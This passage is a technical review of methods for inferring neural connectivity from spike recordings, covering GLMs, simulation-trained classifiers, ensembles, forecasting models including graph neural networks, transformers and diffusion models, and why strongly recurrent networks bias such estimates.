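The sparsity penalty reduces errors of this kind. It subtracts α × Σ_j |h_ij| from L_i, where h_ij here is the filter's height and α is a constant. A weight can move away from zero only if the unexplained coincidences exceed α, so weakly supported weights stay at exactly zero and the others shrink a little. In effect, the experimenter assumes that most neurons are not connected.

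In the network with varied parameters, the penalty raised precision but lost some real connections. Some of these losses were probably avoidable, because Zaytsev and colleagues saved computing time by using one value of α for all neurons, and it was too strong for some.

Enforcing Dale's law during the fit would also use prior knowledge, but it would tie together all of a neuron's outputs, so the problem would no longer split into separate parts, each with a single peak. Zaytsev and colleagues decided against it because only 15 percent of the errors on excitatory connections in the matched test violated the law.

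They also compared the GLM with lagged cross-correlation on the network with a hidden chain. The correlations showed the chain's groups of neurons more faintly than the GLM did, and they did not show the direction in which activity would travel along the chain.

The GLM's main drawback was the computing resources it needed. Fitting it to 1,000 neurons took half an hour on a supercomputer, using about 100 terabytes of memory and roughly 100,000 processor threads.

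### Filters at submillisecond resolution

Zaytsev and colleagues gave all their filters an exponential shape partly because the integral in L_i then has an exact formula. There is no such formula for more flexible filters, so most GLM software divides time into bins and stores the recent activity of every neuron for every bin. This table can become very large when the bins are short. In *Scalable inference of functional neural connectivity at submillisecond timescales*, Medvedeva, Williams and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would take up about 1 to 125 gigabytes for 200 neurons recorded for 10 to 100 minutes in bins of 0.1 to 1 millisecond.

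Short bins matter because the effect of a synapse rises and falls within one to five milliseconds, and even one-millisecond bins blur its peak. Because short bins are so numerous, the model is usually fitted to one batch of them at a time. But neurons fire so rarely that each batch gives a noisy estimate of how to adjust the weights. With 250 neurons and 1,000 seconds of data in 0.1-millisecond bins, fitting in batches took five hours and still gave inaccurate filters.

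Medvedeva and colleagues store only the spike times and approximate the integral in one of two ways:

- **Monte Carlo sampling** divides the recording into equal intervals, picks a random moment in each, and averages the model's rate over these moments. It picks new moments at every step of the fit. For a recording of 2.7 hours, they used two million moments, or about one every five milliseconds.
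- **Polynomial approximation** replaces the exponential with a quadratic curve that is close to it over the neuron's usual range of rates. L_i then becomes quadratic in the weights, and the computer can find the best weights directly by solving a set of linear equations.

The polynomial method is faster but less accurate, so they also tested a hybrid that starts from the polynomial solution and refines it with Monte Carlo sampling. They built each filter from three to five standard curves that rise quickly and decay slowly, as synaptic effects do.

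The Monte Carlo and hybrid methods recovered the filters most accurately on simulated networks of up to 350 neurons, with 10 percent of possible connections present. The simulated spikes came from a GLM, so the fitted model was close to the one that generated the data. Medvedeva and colleagues scored the shape of the filters rather than the number of correct connections, so their result can't be compared with Zaytsev and colleagues' error rate.

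They then fitted the model to 106 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory whose subregions have well-known wiring. Neurons in CA3 excite one another and also excite neurons in CA1, while few connections run back from CA1 to CA3. The fit agreed with this, finding likely excitatory connections in 3.8 percent of pairs within CA3, 1.0 percent of pairs from CA3 to CA1, and 0.2 percent of pairs from CA1 to CA3. Cross-region connections tended to have longer delays. This is encouraging, but it checks only averages, and the counts are small (18 connections from CA3 to CA1 and 3 in the other direction).

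They also compared the filters with correlograms. With only 500 seconds of data, the hybrid method matched the correlograms of the full recording fairly well. But a GLM is useful because it should disagree with the correlogram when common input creates a false peak, so close agreement is not evidence that it has removed any false peaks.

In a fit to 623 neurons recorded with several probes, the inferred connections followed the boundaries between probes. Medvedeva and colleagues attribute this to differences in recording quality, sampling or local activity, and they therefore based their main analysis on a single probe.

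Their filters cover only four to six milliseconds, so the model cannot represent slow changes that many neurons share. They suggest adding such changes to the model as a separate term. They say the current model has trouble telling a direct synapse from other causes of correlated firing.

### Training a classifier on simulated pairs

The classifier approach uses labeled examples instead of a formula for the firing rate. The experimenter simulates a large circuit, computes a correlogram for each pair of neurons, and labels the pair according to whether a synapse connects them. A neural network learns to predict the labels from the correlograms. The experimenter then applies the trained network to real correlograms, which have no labels.

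Endo, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *A convolutional neural network for estimating synaptic connectivity from spike trains*, built a classifier of this kind called CoNNECT. It takes a correlogram with 100 one-millisecond bins and outputs the probability of a connection and an estimate of its strength in millivolts. They trained its roughly 50,000 parameters on about 80,000 pairs from a simulated network of 1,000 neurons. The neurons followed the multiple-timescale adaptive threshold (MAT) model, in which a neuron's threshold jumps after each spike and then gradually falls. They added slow oscillations to the input of some neurons to imitate the large fluctuations seen in living brains.

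CoNNECT is easier to use than GLMCC, the same group's method of fitting a curve to each correlogram, because it has no settings to adjust for each dataset. Endo and colleagues compared the two on new simulations, using two hours of activity from groups of 50 neurons. CoNNECT did better on spikes from MAT neurons, and GLMCC did better on spikes from Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The researchers point out that each method did better on the type of simulation used to develop it. A classifier can therefore have an advantage on test data from a separate simulation if that simulation is of the same type as the one used for training.

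With longer recordings, CoNNECT missed fewer connections but reported nearly as many false ones. Some of the false ones came from indirect influence through other neurons, which produced sharp peaks that both GLMCC and CoNNECT classified as connections. Each method analyzes one pair of neurons at a time, so unlike the full GLM, neither can attribute a pair's correlation to the activity of other neurons.

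Endo and colleagues then applied CoNNECT to recordings from three areas of monkey cortex and inferred connections in 0.4 to 0.6 percent of pairs. The true wiring was unknown, so they split each recording in half and compared the results. Many connections appeared in only one half, although the strong excitatory ones were fairly consistent. This consistency is weak evidence that the connections are real, because steady common input would create the same false connection in both halves.

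Unlike the simulated correlograms, those from the real recordings also had a gap in the middle, where the effect of a synapse begins, because the software that assigns spikes to neurons missed many that occurred almost simultaneously. Endo and colleagues therefore cut the central four milliseconds out of both the real and the simulated correlograms.

### Combining estimators

Different estimators make different mistakes, so a weighted combination can be better than any of them alone. Chambers and colleagues tested this on their six simulated networks with seven pairwise measures, including a corrected spike count, correlation, mutual information and transfer entropy. They used a random search to look for the weights that gave the most excitatory connections at 80 percent precision. The combination found about 1,000 more connections than the best single measure. The relative gain was largest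 with wide time bins, where each measure did worse alone.

Even a poor estimator can be useful in such a combination. With bins of 40 or 80 milliseconds, one of the largest weights went to a version of mutual information that counts only spikes in the same bin. This measure finds few connections by itself because it ignores direction.

The weights also transferred well between networks. With 5-millisecond bins, the weights from one network recovered 97 percent as many connections in another network as that network's own weights did. However, all six networks were generated the same way, so this doesn't show that the weights would work on living tissue. Transfer between bin widths was worse. Weights from 5- or 20-millisecond bins kept about 87 percent of the connections when used with 10-millisecond bins.

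Donner and colleagues went further by training a neural network to combine six estimators, and by testing the result on both simulated circuits and living cells. The six were:

- a count of near-coincident spikes, compared with the count after jittering
- a smoothed correlogram, which separates fast peaks from slow background
- the spike time tiling coefficient, based on the share of one neuron's spikes that fall within a short window around the other's
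- GLMCC
- transfer entropy
- a full GLM that uses the past spikes of all the recorded neurons.

Each estimator gives every pair of neurons a score and a strength. The ensemble, a network with two hidden layers of ten units each, takes the resulting 12 numbers for each pair and outputs the probabilities that the connection is excitatory, inhibitory or absent.

In the simulations, the ranking of the six methods depended on how strongly the circuit burst. Transfer entropy and the full GLM did well when network-wide bursts were rare, but much worse when they occurred about once a second. The average precision of transfer entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.55, mostly because of false positives. Conditioning a GLM on the whole network is therefore not enough to keep bursts from degrading its performance. GLMCC was less affected by bursting, apart from its dip at the intermediate burst rate.

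The ensemble did better than all six single methods at every burst rate. Its largest gain was at the intermediate rate, where its average precision was 0.88 and its Matthews correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.65 on both for GLMCC, the best single method. The Matthews scores are somewhat optimistic because Donner and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest score against the ground truth.

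Much of the gain came from inhibitory connections, which are harder to detect. GLMCC found most of the excitatory connections but missed many of the inhibitory ones. Donner and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to the ensemble's decisions. Many inputs carried information about excitation, but only about two, the strengths estimated by the full GLM and by GLMCC, carried information about inhibition. The full GLM did not find excitatory synapses especially well, so a ranking by overall score would not have shown its value for inhibition.

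When Donner and colleagues cut their one-hour simulations to 30, 15 and 10 minutes, every method lost accuracy. GLMCC lost the most, and the ensemble remained the most accurate.

### A test against patch-clamp recordings

The more demanding test used cultures of living neurons. Donner and colleagues first recorded a culture on an electrode array for about three hours. They then patched one neuron and measured the currents flowing into it while the array recorded spikes from the cells around it. A regression identified the neurons whose spikes were reliably followed by a current. Across three patched cells, this gave 26 connections among 131 pairs. These labels are also inferred, though from a much more direct signal than spike timing. Donner and colleagues note that stimulating the sending neurons one by one would give stronger evidence.

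The ensemble was the same one as before, trained only on simulations. The table shows how it and three of the six estimators did:

| Method | Connections reported | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLMCC | 39 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Transfer entropy | 38 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Smoothed correlogram | 53 | 23 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Ensemble | 26 | 17 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The ensemble had the best Matthews correlation, at 0.56, followed by the smoothed correlogram at 0.49. (Donner and colleagues give GLMCC a score of 0.37, but the counts in the table give about 0.26.) The smoothed correlogram would be the better choice for someone who wants to miss as few synapses as possible. It found 23 of the 26, but also reported 30 that weren't there.

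These results are good evidence that training on simulations can transfer to real tissue, but the scores were lower than in the simulations even though the recordings were three times as long. The sample had only 26 connections, so the ensemble's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.8. About 20 percent of the pairs were connected, compared with 5 percent in the simulations, and precision would probably be lower in more sparsely connected tissue.

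In the six cultures without patch-clamp labels, about a fifth of the connections the ensemble reported were not significant under any of the six estimators. Some may be real synapses for which each estimator gave only weak evidence, but there was no way to check.

### Adapting the classifier to the tissue

A classifier trained on simulations fails when real correlograms look different from simulated ones. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-adaptive matching bridges synthetic and in vivo neural dynamics*, tried to fix this with a method called DeepDAM, which uses real recordings during training even though they have no labels. It trains a neural network on two tasks at once:

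1. The network learns to classify simulated pairs, whose labels are known.
2. It also learns to represent real and simulated correlograms in the same way, so that real pairs fall into the same clusters as the simulated pairs they resemble.

Each real pair is then given the label of its cluster, and the network trains on these provisional labels too. Pairs far from every cluster centre are left out until the network can assign them to a cluster more confidently.

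Sheng and colleagues tested DeepDAM on recordings from region CA1 of the mouse hippocampus, published in 2017 by English and colleagues. In those experiments, an electrode next to one neuron made it fire, and the experimenters checked which other neurons responded. DeepDAM was given only the spikes that occurred without stimulation. Its Matthews correlation was 0.91 on average over ten training runs, and 0.97 when the runs' predictions for each pair were combined by vote. GLMCC scored 0.62 and CoNNECT 0.58. The same neural network without the adaptation steps scored 0.61, so the adaptation probably accounts for most of the gain. With only 20 minutes of data, DeepDAM did better than the other methods did with the full recordings.

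English and colleagues' data came with two statistical tests for whether a neuron had responded, and Sheng and colleagues computed these scores only on the easier pairs, where both tests agreed. On a larger set that included the ambiguous pairs, DeepDAM disagreed with each test on some of them, and nobody knows which was right.

The journal eLife published the paper with an assessment that called it a valuable contribution supported by "incomplete evidence". The two reviewers, whose comments appear alongside *Domain-adaptive matching bridges synthetic and in vivo neural dynamics*, liked the idea but had several reservations:

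- The test used a single small dataset, which is too little for a strong conclusion.
- Excitatory neurons in CA1 have few connections with one another. The method may work less well in the cortex or in CA3, where such connections are common.
- Sheng and colleagues did not compare DeepDAM with the method that English and colleagues had developed for the same data.
- They did not show how different the simulation and the tissue can be before the method fails.

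One reviewer suggested settling the last point with two simulations, one standing in for the real tissue. The experimenter could then increase the difference between them step by step and measure when accuracy drops. This would be a useful test for any classifier trained on simulated spikes, and Endo and colleagues' comparison of MAT and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons is a simple version of it. In their reply, Sheng and colleagues said they would run such tests, including on strongly recurrent networks, and would add the missing comparison.

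## Models trained to predict activity

The classifiers in the last section learn from simulated pairs of neurons with labeled connections. A model trained to forecast activity needs no labels, because it learns to predict later activity in the same recording. The experimenter adjusts the parameters of a flexible model, such as a neural network, until it predicts the circuit's next state from the current one. If the model contains a weight matrix, the experimenter reads the connections from it. If not, the model's Jacobian shows how much each unit's predicted activity depends on the current activity of every other unit.

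The GLM is a simple example of a model trained to predict activity. More flexible models can fit neurons whose equations are unknown, but they can also reach the same prediction in more ways, so a good prediction is weaker evidence that the wiring is right.

### How the wrong wiring can forecast well

Suppose neuron A excites neuron C, whose next activity is 0.5 times A's current activity plus noise of variance 1. Neuron B has no synapse onto C. The activities of A and B each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99 because both neurons follow the same stimulus.

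A model that puts all the weight on B predicts C's activity as 0.5 × B. This adds an error of 0.5 × (A − B), whose variance is 0.25 × (2 − 2 × 0.99) = 0.005. The forecast error rises from 1 to 1.005, or half a percent, even though the model misses the connection from A to C and includes a false one from B to C.

A long recording can reveal a difference this small. When a fit includes both neurons, the typical error in each weight is about 0.22 with 1,000 independent time points and about 0.02 with 100,000. If A and B always had identical activity, the fit could not separate their weights, however long the recording.

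A new stimulus that makes A and B independent reveals the mistake, because the added error rises to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a hundred times what it was. Conditions absent from training are therefore a much harder test of a model's wiring than more of the same data.

### Recovering a million weights

The best result for this approach comes from Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*. They simulated 1,000 neurons of four types, with every neuron connected to every other, using the equation

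dx_i/dt = −x_i/τ_i + s_i tanh(x_i) + g Σ_j W_ij tanh(x_j).

The first term makes activity decay, and the second lets a neuron sustain its own activity. The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. The four types differ in τ and s.

They then trained a graph neural network, a model in which each neuron is a node that receives messages from other nodes. It predicts each neuron's rate of change as

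φ(a_i, x_i) + Σ_j W_ij ψ(x_j).

Here φ and ψ are small neural networks that all the neurons share, and W is a table of a million adjustable weights. Each neuron also has its own pair of adjustable numbers, a_i, which lets φ treat different types of neurons differently. Training adjusts all of these at once to reduce the forecast error.

The forecasts alone don't determine the signs of the weights, because reversing the signs of both ψ and W leaves the forecasts unchanged. Allier and colleagues therefore penalized any ψ that falls as the sender's activity rises. Without this penalty, the model could forecast perfectly but give every excitatory connection an inhibitory weight.

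After training on 100,000 time points, the learned W matched the true one with an R² of 1.00, accounting for essentially all the variation in the true weights. The pairs of numbers a_i formed four tight clusters, one for each type of neuron. When Allier and colleagues fixed these numbers so that the model treated all neurons as the same type, the learned W still matched the true one well, with an R² of 0.92, but long forecasts worsened much more.

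Several variations on the test also worked:

- With 8,000 neurons, 64 million weights and some noise, R² was again 1.00.
- With only 5 percent of the connections present, the model recovered the weights accurately if training included a penalty on nonzero weights.
- With noise about a tenth as strong as the signal, the model still recovered both the weights and the shared functions.
- With a hidden outside signal that scaled the inputs to half of 2,048 neurons, the model recovered the signal as well as the weights, each with an R² of 0.99.

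The amount of data helps explain the success. Up to 100,000 time points constrained each neuron's 1,000 incoming weights, and accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 time points.

However, Allier and colleagues' model has the same form as the simulator's equation, with φ in place of the first two terms and ψ in place of tanh, and it used the activity of every neuron. They leave transmission delays, changing connections and indirect measurements such as calcium imaging to future work. They also drew the weights from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few values far larger than the rest. These values dominate R², so an R² of 1.00 doesn't guarantee that the many weak connections are right.

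Long forecasts were a poor guide to the wiring even here. Starting from a state that was not in the training data, the model predicted the next 400 time points with an R² of 0.94, but by 800 time points this had fallen to 0.36. The model's weights were nearly perfect, but small errors accumulated over the forecast.

In *BACE*, a forecasting model trained on artificial signals from eight regions gave its largest weights to the true connections. The Saalfeld Lab's *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* is a more realistic test, using a simulation of the fly's visual system with 13,741 neurons and about 434,000 connections. The researchers gave the model the list of connections, and it learned their effective weights from activity. In *GNN Testing*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld deleted half of the connections from both the simulator and the trained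 model and compared their activity. The lab reports that the model correctly predicted the effects of removing connections. This is a harder test than forecasting the intact circuit, but because the model was given the connections, it doesn't show whether a model can find them from activity.

### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann and colleagues asked whether accurate forecasts of activity imply correct wiring. Their simulated zebrafish larva has a body, swims in a virtual dish, and turns to follow moving stripes, as real larvae do. The researchers recorded 36 units, whose activity lies between 0 and 1, for 400,000 time steps of one millisecond. Eight units respond to the direction of motion, 24 combine signals from these eight, and four control swimming and turning. The researchers trained and tested models on three patterns of motion and held back a fourth.

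Before training any models, they tested how well the true circuit forecast activity. With the visual input, its error was as close to zero as the computer's arithmetic allows. With the visual input set to zero, it did worse than a trivial baseline that repeats each unit's last value for the next 256 milliseconds. Without input, the circuit's predicted activity dies away, but the activity being forecast continues as long as the stripes keep moving, as the baseline assumes. Ranking models by forecast error without supplying the input would therefore favour a baseline with no wiring over the correct circuit.

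For the main test, the researchers supplied the visual input and used an automated search to find forecasting models. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the models as computer programs, and the search trained and scored each one. Gemini then modified the promising programs, up to 500 in total. The researchers warned Gemini in the prompt that the test would include unfamiliar visual patterns and that the forecasting model had to capture the causal rules, but the search ranked programs only by their error on familiar patterns.

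Averaged over the forecast, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of established forecasting methods. It also had the wrong wiring. In a second search, Lueckmann and colleagues added information about the circuit's structure to the prompt. The table compares the top program from each search, with the median of each search's 50 best programs in brackets:

| Error | Search without structure | Search with structure |
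|---|---|---|
| Forecast, familiar motion | 0.00005 (0.00009) | 0.00001 (0.00004) |
| Forecast, new motion | 0.140 (0.0083) | 0.00027 (0.00030) |
| Jacobian, compared with the true circuit | 8.33 (7.58) | 0.26 (0.34) |
| Response to activated units, at rest | 0.27 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Response to activated units, while swimming | 0.29 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.03) |

The best program without structural information had an average error of 0.005 percent of the activity range on familiar motion and 14 percent on the new pattern.

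The Jacobian helps explain the failure. In the true circuit, the 24 combining units have no memory and depend entirely on the eight motion units. In the program, they depended mostly on one another's past activity. This shortcut works because the circuit changes slowly. A motion unit moves only 1 percent of the way towards its new level each millisecond, or 0.2 percent during a swim, so the combining units' last values are nearly enough to predict their next ones. As with neurons A and B, the combining units' past activity carries almost the same information as the motion units' activity.

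Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by their performance on new stimuli or perturbations. This is a better test than familiar data, but the table suggests that one new stimulus isn't enough. The 50 best programs of the first search had a median error on the new motion one-seventeenth of the top program's, but their median Jacobian error was only 9 percent lower. Half of the 50 had Jacobian errors between 7.55 and 7.73, so programs that did fairly well on the new motion still had the wrong wiring. Some of the Jacobian error may come from the artificial states in which the researchers measured it.

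### What the supplied wiring contributes

The search with structural information nearly eliminated both errors. The program recovered the sign and relative strength of the connections from the motion units to the combining units, although the prompt listed only which of these connections exist. This is useful for anyone who has a wiring diagram from electron microscopy and needs the connection strengths.

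However, the prompt contained much more than a list of connections. It gave the three groups of units, each motion unit's own visual input, and the fact that swimming changes how quickly these units respond. It also specified that the combining units do not depend on their own past, which ruled out the shortcut the first search had found. Lueckmann and colleagues did not test these hints separately, so it is unclear how much the list of connections would have achieved alone. They also recorded every unit without noise.

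According to a seminar abstract on World Wide, networks that share a connectome and perform the same task can still have different dynamics, because a wiring diagram does not specify every property that affects a circuit's activity. Recording even a small subset of the neurons can remove this ambiguity.

General rules about wiring can also help when no diagram exists. Another group simulated two circuits, each with two areas of 250 spiking neurons. In one, area A sends connections to area B but receives none back. In the other, the connections run both ways. They tuned the circuits to have almost identical activity, with both areas responding to a stimulus in about half of the trials and staying quiet in the rest.

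They then fitted two kinds of recurrent network to the simulated spikes. One was a standard network with unrestricted connections. The other had spiking neurons that obeyed Dale's law, inhibitory neurons that connected only within their own area, and a penalty on connections between areas. The standard network matched unseen trials better. But when the researchers switched area B off or on, its predicted change in the response rate was off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained network. For example, when they silenced area B, the standard network responded on every trial, while the response rate of the true circuits changed by at most about 3 points.

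Removing the constraints one at a time showed that Dale's law and local inhibition mattered most, while spikes and the penalty made little difference. This is probably because the simulated perturbations act on one type of cell. If a model has the wrong sign for a neuron's outputs, or lets inhibition reach the wrong area, it will mispredict even the immediate effect of activating that neuron.

The same ranking held for recordings from six areas of mouse cortex. The standard network fitted ordinary trials better, but the constrained network was significantly better at predicting how silencing an area changed the mouse's behaviour. Its average error on those predictions was still 16 points. Neither network recovers individual synapses, and the researchers consider their method unsuitable for that. Their result supports the narrower claim that a better fit to ordinary activity can come with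 a worse account of which area influences which.

### Reading connections from attention

Many newer models of neural activity are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (Kodama and Loparo, 2025) tests whether connections can be inferred from one of them, Neuroformer. Neuroformer takes a recording as a sequence of spikes, each labeled with its neuron and the time since the previous spike, and learns to predict the next spike.

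For each prediction, a transformer assigns every earlier spike an attention weight that sets how much the spike contributes. Kodama and Loparo averaged the attention weights from neuron i's spikes to neuron j's earlier spikes, and used this average as the strength of the connection from j to i. Attention weights can't be negative, so the method can't directly represent inhibition.

The test circuit had 300 integrate-and-fire neurons, three of which were hubs with unusually strong outputs. The recording contained about a million spikes, or roughly 3,300 per neuron. Kodama and Loparo compared the attention averages and the weights of a fitted GLM with the true weights:

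| Comparison with the ground truth | GLM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weights, Pearson r² | 0.262 | 0.110 |
| Connection weights, Spearman r² | 0.164 | 0.132 |
| Strengths without signs, Pearson r² | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Shared input, Pearson r² | 0.481 | 0.536 |
| Shared input, Spearman r² | 0.636 | 0.670 |

(The Spearman value for the transformer's strengths without signs is −0.007. A squared correlation can't be negative, so the numbers may be some other statistic.)

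The transformer was worse than the GLM at recovering connections, and neither did well. The GLM of Zaytsev and colleagues was far more accurate, but it was fitted to about four times as many spikes per neuron, from a different circuit.

The last two rows score the shared-input matrix, which is W multiplied by its own transpose and has a large i, j entry when neurons i and j receive similar inputs. Kodama and Loparo conclude that the transformer captures this higher-order structure even though its estimates of individual connections are noisy. The evidence that it beats the GLM is weak, because the gaps are small and a third measure, which compares the overall spectra of the two matrices, favoured the GLM. The three hubs may also explain much of the high scores. If a few neurons dominate the input to all the others, a method that identifies those few gets most of the shared-input matrix right.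 An ordinary covariance matrix would have been a useful baseline, because common input contributes to it directly.

### Connections from a diffusion model

*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) applies the training method of diffusion image generators to neural activity. The method adds noise to short windows of activity and trains a network to estimate that noise. The network thereby learns the gradient of the log-probability of the data, which is the direction in which a small change would make a window more likely. The method then derives connections from these gradients.

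A circuit with one sender and one receiver shows why this works. Let the receiver's next activity be w × x + ε, where x is the sender's present activity, with variance s², and ε is noise of variance n². For Gaussian signals, the gradient with respect to the receiver's next activity is −ε/n². The gradient with respect to the sender's present activity is wε/n² − x/s². Multiply the two and average over time. The noise is independent of x, so the part that contains x vanishes, leaving

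−w/n².

Reversing the sign gives the weight divided by the receiver's noise variance. Kinger and colleagues prove that the same holds for many neurons and nonlinear dynamics, with the average Jacobian in place of w, if the noise is additive and Gaussian and every neuron is recorded. Unlike Granger causality, the estimate keeps the sign of the connection. But like a Granger score, it depends on the receiver's noise, so halving the noise variance doubles the apparent strength of the same synapse. For slower influences, the window also includes the moments in between, which separates a direct delayed effect from one that passes through intermediate steps.

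In small simulated networks with a tanh nonlinearity and 10 percent of connections present, the method had an ROC area of 0.83, while five other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.60. But its average precision was only 0.24, compared with 0.10 for guessing, and two of the other methods also reached 0.24. The paper gives the network size as 20 neurons in one place and 10 in another.

With 80 neurons, the ROC area averaged 0.62. The method failed when the simulated noise was weak, but with strong noise and 3,000 time points its ROC area reached 0.82, while the three simpler methods stayed at chance. On linear networks of the same size, its F1 was 0.16, lower than the 0.18 that would result from reporting every pair as connected at a density of 10 percent, though Kinger and colleagues describe the result as a modest signal.

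On recordings from worms, the training loss correlated only weakly (−0.15) with accuracy against the anatomical wiring, so it was almost useless for choosing between versions of the model. Kinger and colleagues instead chose settings that made the estimated connections strong compared with those from time-shuffled data. This doesn't require knowing the true wiring, so experimenters could do it with any recording.

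The worm data cover 80 neurons in 21 animals, imaged four times a second. The table compares the inferred connections with the anatomical wiring and with the atlas of signal propagation by Randi and colleagues:

| Method | ROC area, anatomy | Rank correlation with anatomical strength | ROC area, signal atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.581 | 0.202 | 0.637 |
| Correlation | 0.576 | 0.106 | 0.596 |
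| Granger causality | 0.548 | 0.066 | 0.602 |

The diffusion model did best on every measure, but it was only negligibly better than plain correlation at finding anatomical connections. Three other neural networks trained on the same recordings, including a transformer that predicts the next time step, scored between 0.503 and 0.507 on the same task, which is essentially chance level.

The methods also differed in which connections they scored as strongest. The rank correlation between the diffusion model's scores and those of ordinary correlation was 0.17. It was 0.10 between the diffusion model and Granger causality, and 0.24 between ordinary correlation and Granger causality. Of the diffusion model's 100 strongest connections, 46 were also in correlation's top 100, but only 8 were in Granger causality's. Two random lists of 100 from the 6,320 possible connections would share one or two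 on average. An experimenter who used the worm recordings to choose 100 connections to test would mostly choose different ones depending on the method, even though the three methods' ROC areas, measured against the anatomy, differ by less than 0.04.

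## Systematic errors in strongly recurrent networks

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that explaining away common input can fail even with long recordings of every neuron, which ought to be enough for it to work. Strongly recurrent networks contain many highly correlated but unconnected pairs of neurons, and a wide range of estimators, including sophisticated ones, inferred connections between them. More data does not remove this bias, according to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution*. The bias arises when the estimator's model differs from the process that generated the activity, as it always does to some degree for real neurons.

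### The ring

Das and Fiete simulated neurons arranged in a ring. The strength of a connection depends only on the distance between the two neurons, so every neuron has the same profile of connections, and each row of W is the row above shifted by one place. The profile is shaped like a Mexican hat. In the usual version, a neuron excites its neighbours, inhibits neurons somewhat further away, and has almost no effect on the rest.

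Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, reused the network at its strongest setting and listed its parameters. It has 100 neurons, and the weight between two neurons d places apart is

W = exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − a × exp(−d²/2σ₂²),

with σ₁ = 6.98, σ₂ = 7.00 and a = 1.0005. This is the difference between two almost identical bell curves. With these values, the weight is negative at every distance, so no neuron excites any other. The inhibition between immediate neighbours is about 0.0006. It peaks at 0.0023 for neurons nine or ten places apart, and by 25 places it has fallen to about 3 percent of that peak. The hat's "excitatory" centre is therefore only a region of weaker inhibition.

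The input to the neurons at each moment is

g = r W s + b(1 + ξ).

Here s is a trace of each neuron's recent spikes, which jumps by 1 at every spike and decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The constant b is an excitatory drive that all the neurons share, and ξ is noise private to each neuron. A neuron fires when its input crosses a threshold. The parameter r multiplies every weight, so changing it alters how strongly the neurons interact but not which ones connect.

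### From weak coupling to memory

When r is small, private noise determines most spikes and the neurons are nearly uncorrelated. When r is large, activity gathers into evenly spaced bumps of active neurons, separated by quiet neurons.

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, explain how such patterns arise. The patterns need strong positive feedback to counteract the natural decay of activity. Neurons can provide this feedback by exciting one another or by inhibiting the neurons that inhibit them. In the ring, an active group stays active by silencing the neurons about ten places away on either side, which would otherwise inhibit it. Because the weights are the same all the way round, the pattern is equally stable in any position. A network with a continuous set of stable states like this is a continuous attractor, and it can store a short-term memory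 in the position of its activity.

Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* describes three regimes in Das and Fiete's simulations. Weak recurrence resembles a sensory circuit, medium recurrence amplifies sensory input, and strong recurrence produces memory. Most false connections came from the strong regime.

With the published parameters, a linear analysis of the weights gives a preferred spacing of about 25 neurons between bumps, or four bumps on a ring of 100. Two neurons 25 places apart therefore tend to be active together, although the weight between them is almost zero. Noise makes the whole pattern drift, so these neurons also become active and fall silent together as the bumps move. An estimator may infer a false connection between them unless it accounts for the correlation produced by the rest of the ring.

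*A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) reported a related failure earlier. Its simulated network had weak, sparse connections apart from the strong outputs of a few added "command" neurons. The network produced many highly synchronous events, and the inferred wiring no longer matched the true wiring, even for the weak connections. The paper attributed this to a lack of variety in the activity. A long enough recording can overcome that problem if the neurons sometimes fire separately, but not the one Das and Fiete identified.

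### Why a small mismatch becomes a large error

Suppose neuron A drives neurons B and C, each with weight 0.5. B and C have no synapse between them, and each has private noise of variance 1. The experimenter records all three and fits a model that accounts for A's influence but is slightly wrong, perhaps because it assumes that a spike's effect fades faster than it does. The model's version of A's activity has a correlation of about 0.975 with the activity that actually drives B and C, so it leaves 5 percent of A's variance unexplained.

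B and C both receive the unexplained part. If A's variance is S, this part adds 0.5² × 0.05 × S = 0.0125 S to the variance of each of them, and the same amount to their covariance. After the model has subtracted what it can, the correlation that remains between B and C is

0.0125 S / (1 + 0.0125 S).

If A's variance is 1, this partial correlation is about 0.01, which is negligible. If A also has a feedback loop with strength 0.9, each fluctuation becomes ten times larger in total, as in the linear model. A's variance then rises to 100, and the partial correlation of B and C rises to 0.56.

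| Strength of A's feedback | Variance of A | False partial correlation of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.83 |

The rows differ only in the size of the shared fluctuation. The synapses from A to B and C and the model's 5 percent error are the same in every row.

With feedback of 0.9, the partial correlation of A and B, computed with the model's version of A's activity, is 0.45. A and B have no synapse between them, but their partial correlation is higher than that of the pairs that do, so ranking the pairs by partial correlation would put A and B first.

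The formula does not depend on the length of the recording. More data reduces the random error around 0.56, which makes the false connection more statistically significant. With about 100,000 independent time points, a significance test would detect even the tiny false correlation in the circuit without feedback, although the experimenter could discard that one because it is so small.

Improving the model reduces the false correlation, which disappears if the model explains all of A's variance. But with feedback of 0.9, the model would have to explain at least about 99.8 percent of that variance to keep the false correlation below 0.05.

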